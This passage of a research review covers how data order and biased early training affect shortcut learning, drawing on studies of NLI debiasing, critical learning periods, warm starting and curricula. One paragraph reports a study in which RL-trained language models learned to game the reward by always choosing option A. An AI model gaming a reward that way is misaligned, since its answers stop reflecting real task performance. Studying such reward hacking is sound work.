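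With product of experts, annealing raised ID accuracy by 1.2 points on MNLI and 0.5 on FEVER. It also raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric by 0.5 points, but it lowered HANS accuracy from 68.5% to 66.8% and the F1 score for non-paraphrases on PAWS from 69.4 to 59.8. With softened targets, the average gain on four other inference datasets was about 1.1 points with or without annealing.

Utama and colleagues did not compare annealing with a constant, milder weighting. In Han and colleagues' experiments on digits, a slightly weaker constant setting was enough to restore ID accuracy. The same could be true in Utama and colleagues' experiments, so their results do not show that moving the weight back late in training improves ID accuracy.

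### How quickly a shortcut takes hold

A short biased phase may be enough to teach a model a shortcut. Utama and colleagues added a digit to 30% of the MNLI training pairs as an artificial shortcut and made it match the label in 60% to 90% of those pairs. In fewer than 10,000 training steps, BERT was close to 100% accurate on test pairs where the digit matched the label and close to 0% where it did not. The effect was clearest when the digit matched the label most often in training.

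In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A. On test problems with answers in random positions, the susceptible models quickly shifted towards choosing A during training. Llama 3.1-8B ended up choosing it 94% of the time, compared with 26% without the biased training. The timing of the shift varied between models and runs, and the larger Qwen2.5 models largely resisted the shortcut. A biased phase that is safe for one model may therefore be too long for another, even on the same data.

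### Lasting effects of early data

Experiments on *critical learning periods* suggest that some early damage is permanent. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) trained a network first on blurred images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then on sharp images for 160 more epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm when it started around epoch 30, and little or none when it started late in training.

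Networks recovered quickly from two other early changes, upside-down images and randomly permuted labels. Replacing images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that this is because a network learns nothing from noise but learns to ignore fine detail when trained on blurred images.

Like upside-down images, the photographs in a biased phase stay sharp, so the network can still learn edges, shapes and textures, which favours recovery. But like blurred images, they give only partial information and can lead the network to ignore the rest. Nobody has measured how long a purely biased phase can last before its effects become permanent.

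Networks with two inputs offer a closer parallel. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks (2022)*, one of two image sources was blurry at first and sharp later. After even a short blurry phase, the units that combined the sources encoded only the one that had been sharp from the start. A shortcut might similarly keep a network from using the task features, although in a biased phase those features are intact and just add little to the prediction. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks (2023)* finds critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and traces them to the network's depth and the structure of the data. Early deficits harmed deeper networks more, so results from Rubruck and colleagues' single-hidden-layer network may understate the risk.

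Early training can reduce later accuracy even when the early data are unbiased and undamaged. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network reached 74.4% accuracy this way, compared with 78.0% when it trained on the full dataset from the start. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. The gap almost vanished on an easier dataset of house-number digits. A few epochs on the half-dataset were enough to lower the final accuracy.

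During the second phase, the new examples produced much larger gradients than the familiar ones. Ash and Adams consider this imbalance a likely problem. Rubruck and colleagues, by contrast, attribute part of the benefit of their biased-to-unbiased order to the large errors that exceptions produce. The two accounts are compatible if large errors help a network learn a missing feature but disrupt learning when the new examples resemble the old ones, though no experiment has tested this.

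Warm starting is not always harmful. Ash and Adams closed most of the gap by shrinking the weights towards zero and adding a little noise before the second phase. They also note that their results do not contradict the benefits of pretraining on other data. BERT and Llama had already been pretrained in this way before the language experiments.

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) traced the lasting effect of early data partly to the size of later updates. As weights grow and the learning rate falls, each update changes the network proportionally less. They trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. When they held the size of the weights constant and raised the learning rate again for the second phase, final accuracy was the same for all three sizes of the first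 dataset. Raising the learning rate without holding the size of the weights constant worked less well.

The learning rate is therefore an important and neglected setting for a biased-to-unbiased order. A steadily falling learning rate would increase the influence of the biased phase relative to the unbiased phase. Raising it when unbiased examples become common might help the network replace the shortcut. Lyle and colleagues used random subsets, so their experiments do not test this on spurious correlations.

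### Ordering in standard training

Ordering data by difficulty usually adds little when there is no shortcut to avoid. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 models on image datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they combined 180 ways of enlarging the training set with three orders: easiest first, hardest first and random. No combination gave a statistically significant improvement over ordinary training for 100 epochs. A training set that grew in random order did as well as one that grew by difficulty.

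Easy-first training did help when training was very short (one epoch or about five) and when the data had wrong labels. With wrong labels, it beat both the alternatives and ordinary training. Both situations may matter for the language experiments, because Lee and colleagues trained Llama for only five epochs and a biased-first order would also postpone many mislabelled examples. Some of the gain in ID accuracy could come from these general advantages instead of from weaker reliance on the shortcut.

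Wu and colleagues also found that networks learn examples in a consistent order without any curriculum. Training on easy examples first left that order unchanged, while training on the hardest first made the network learn difficult examples sooner. If biased examples are the easy ones, networks already tend to learn them before the unbiased ones, so starting with them may change little except to delay the unbiased ones.

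These null results have limits. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test data, and two networks with the same accuracy on such data can perform very differently when a shortcut fails. Their easy-first schedules also added examples without dropping the easy ones, so none ended with extra weight on the hard examples. The results are therefore more relevant to the accumulation method that failed for Lee and colleagues than to Lee and colleagues' resampling.

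*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis (2026)* compares a curriculum with random order for language models that write neural network designs. Random order matched or exceeded the curriculum's best score at most steps, and the curriculum was clearly ahead at only one (0.322 against 0.258). Random order was less stable. In one epoch none of its 15 designs worked, though that could be partly chance with so few designs per epoch. The curriculum seems to have made training more reliable without raising the peak score.

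### What could explain the disagreement

The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them isolates the effect of order.

| Study | Data | Pretraining | Bias labels | Unbiased share of the data | Mix at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | MNLI, FEVER, QQP | Yes | Estimated | Below 0.1% on MNLI by the word-overlap rule | Extra unbiased examples |
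| Rubruck and colleagues | Eight cartoon bugs | No | Known | 25% | 25% unbiased in the matched test |
| Barbalau | Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments | Yes | Known for the images | 5% on Waterbirds | Equal numbers of both kinds |
| Zhao and colleagues | Coloured digits | No | Apparently known | 2% | About 62% of the influence from unbiased examples |
| Utama and colleagues | MNLI, FEVER, QQP | Yes | Estimated | As for Lee and colleagues | Weight shifts back towards biased examples |

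Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Lee and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both found that a biased start followed by more emphasis on unbiased examples beats ordinary training, where unbiased examples are rare throughout. Lee and colleagues mostly used ordinary training as their baseline. Only Zhao and colleagues also compared a biased start with training that was balanced from the beginning, and balanced training did better on their data.

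The mix of examples at the end of training could explain why accumulation failed on HANS and PAWS, and why annealing all the way to equal weights failed on PAWS. But it can't explain the result of Zhao and colleagues' ordering test, or the 4-point advantage that Rubruck and colleagues found after an identical final block.

Those two experiments support opposite conclusions, perhaps partly because their biased phases differed in length and purity. Rubruck and colleagues' networks had 48 trials without exceptions before exceptions gradually appeared, while Zhao and colleagues' network had 100 epochs with no unbiased digits. Lee and colleagues' results fall between the two, since their method worked with a short or moderate biased phase but lost most of its benefit on HANS with a long one. The tasks also differ, because the bug rule remains useful after the learner has found its exceptions,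 while a digit's colour is useless once the correlation breaks.

Pretraining alone does not explain why training on biased examples first helped in some experiments and not in others. This order helped pretrained language models and small networks with random initial weights, but it failed in image classifiers both with and without pretraining. Pretraining could still matter in combination with other factors. A pretrained network already has many of the features it needs, so training it on biased examples first may only change how much it relies on them. Running Zhao and colleagues' four schedules on a pretrained network would test this directly.

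The best order may also depend on how accurate the bias labels are. Balancing from the start gives extra weight to real unbiased examples if the labels are true, but also to mislabelled examples if the labels are estimated. Starting with biased examples would delay that problem, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that easy-first training helps when labels are noisy. No study has compared the two approaches while varying the accuracy of the bias scores.

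A balanced start might still work with adapters despite the poor results of reweighting, because reweighting by an auxiliary model's confidence differs from balancing the two groups. Nobody has tested balanced sampling or gradient alignment with adapters or LoRA. If those methods worked as well with them as on coloured digits, a biased start would have no clear advantage.

*What Makes a Good Curriculum? (2025)* compares easy-first, hard-first and random order for language models learning mathematics, using the same data, objective, training budget and optimiser in every run. A similar test of debiasing would also need to use the same final training phase in every run and include an order that starts with balanced data.
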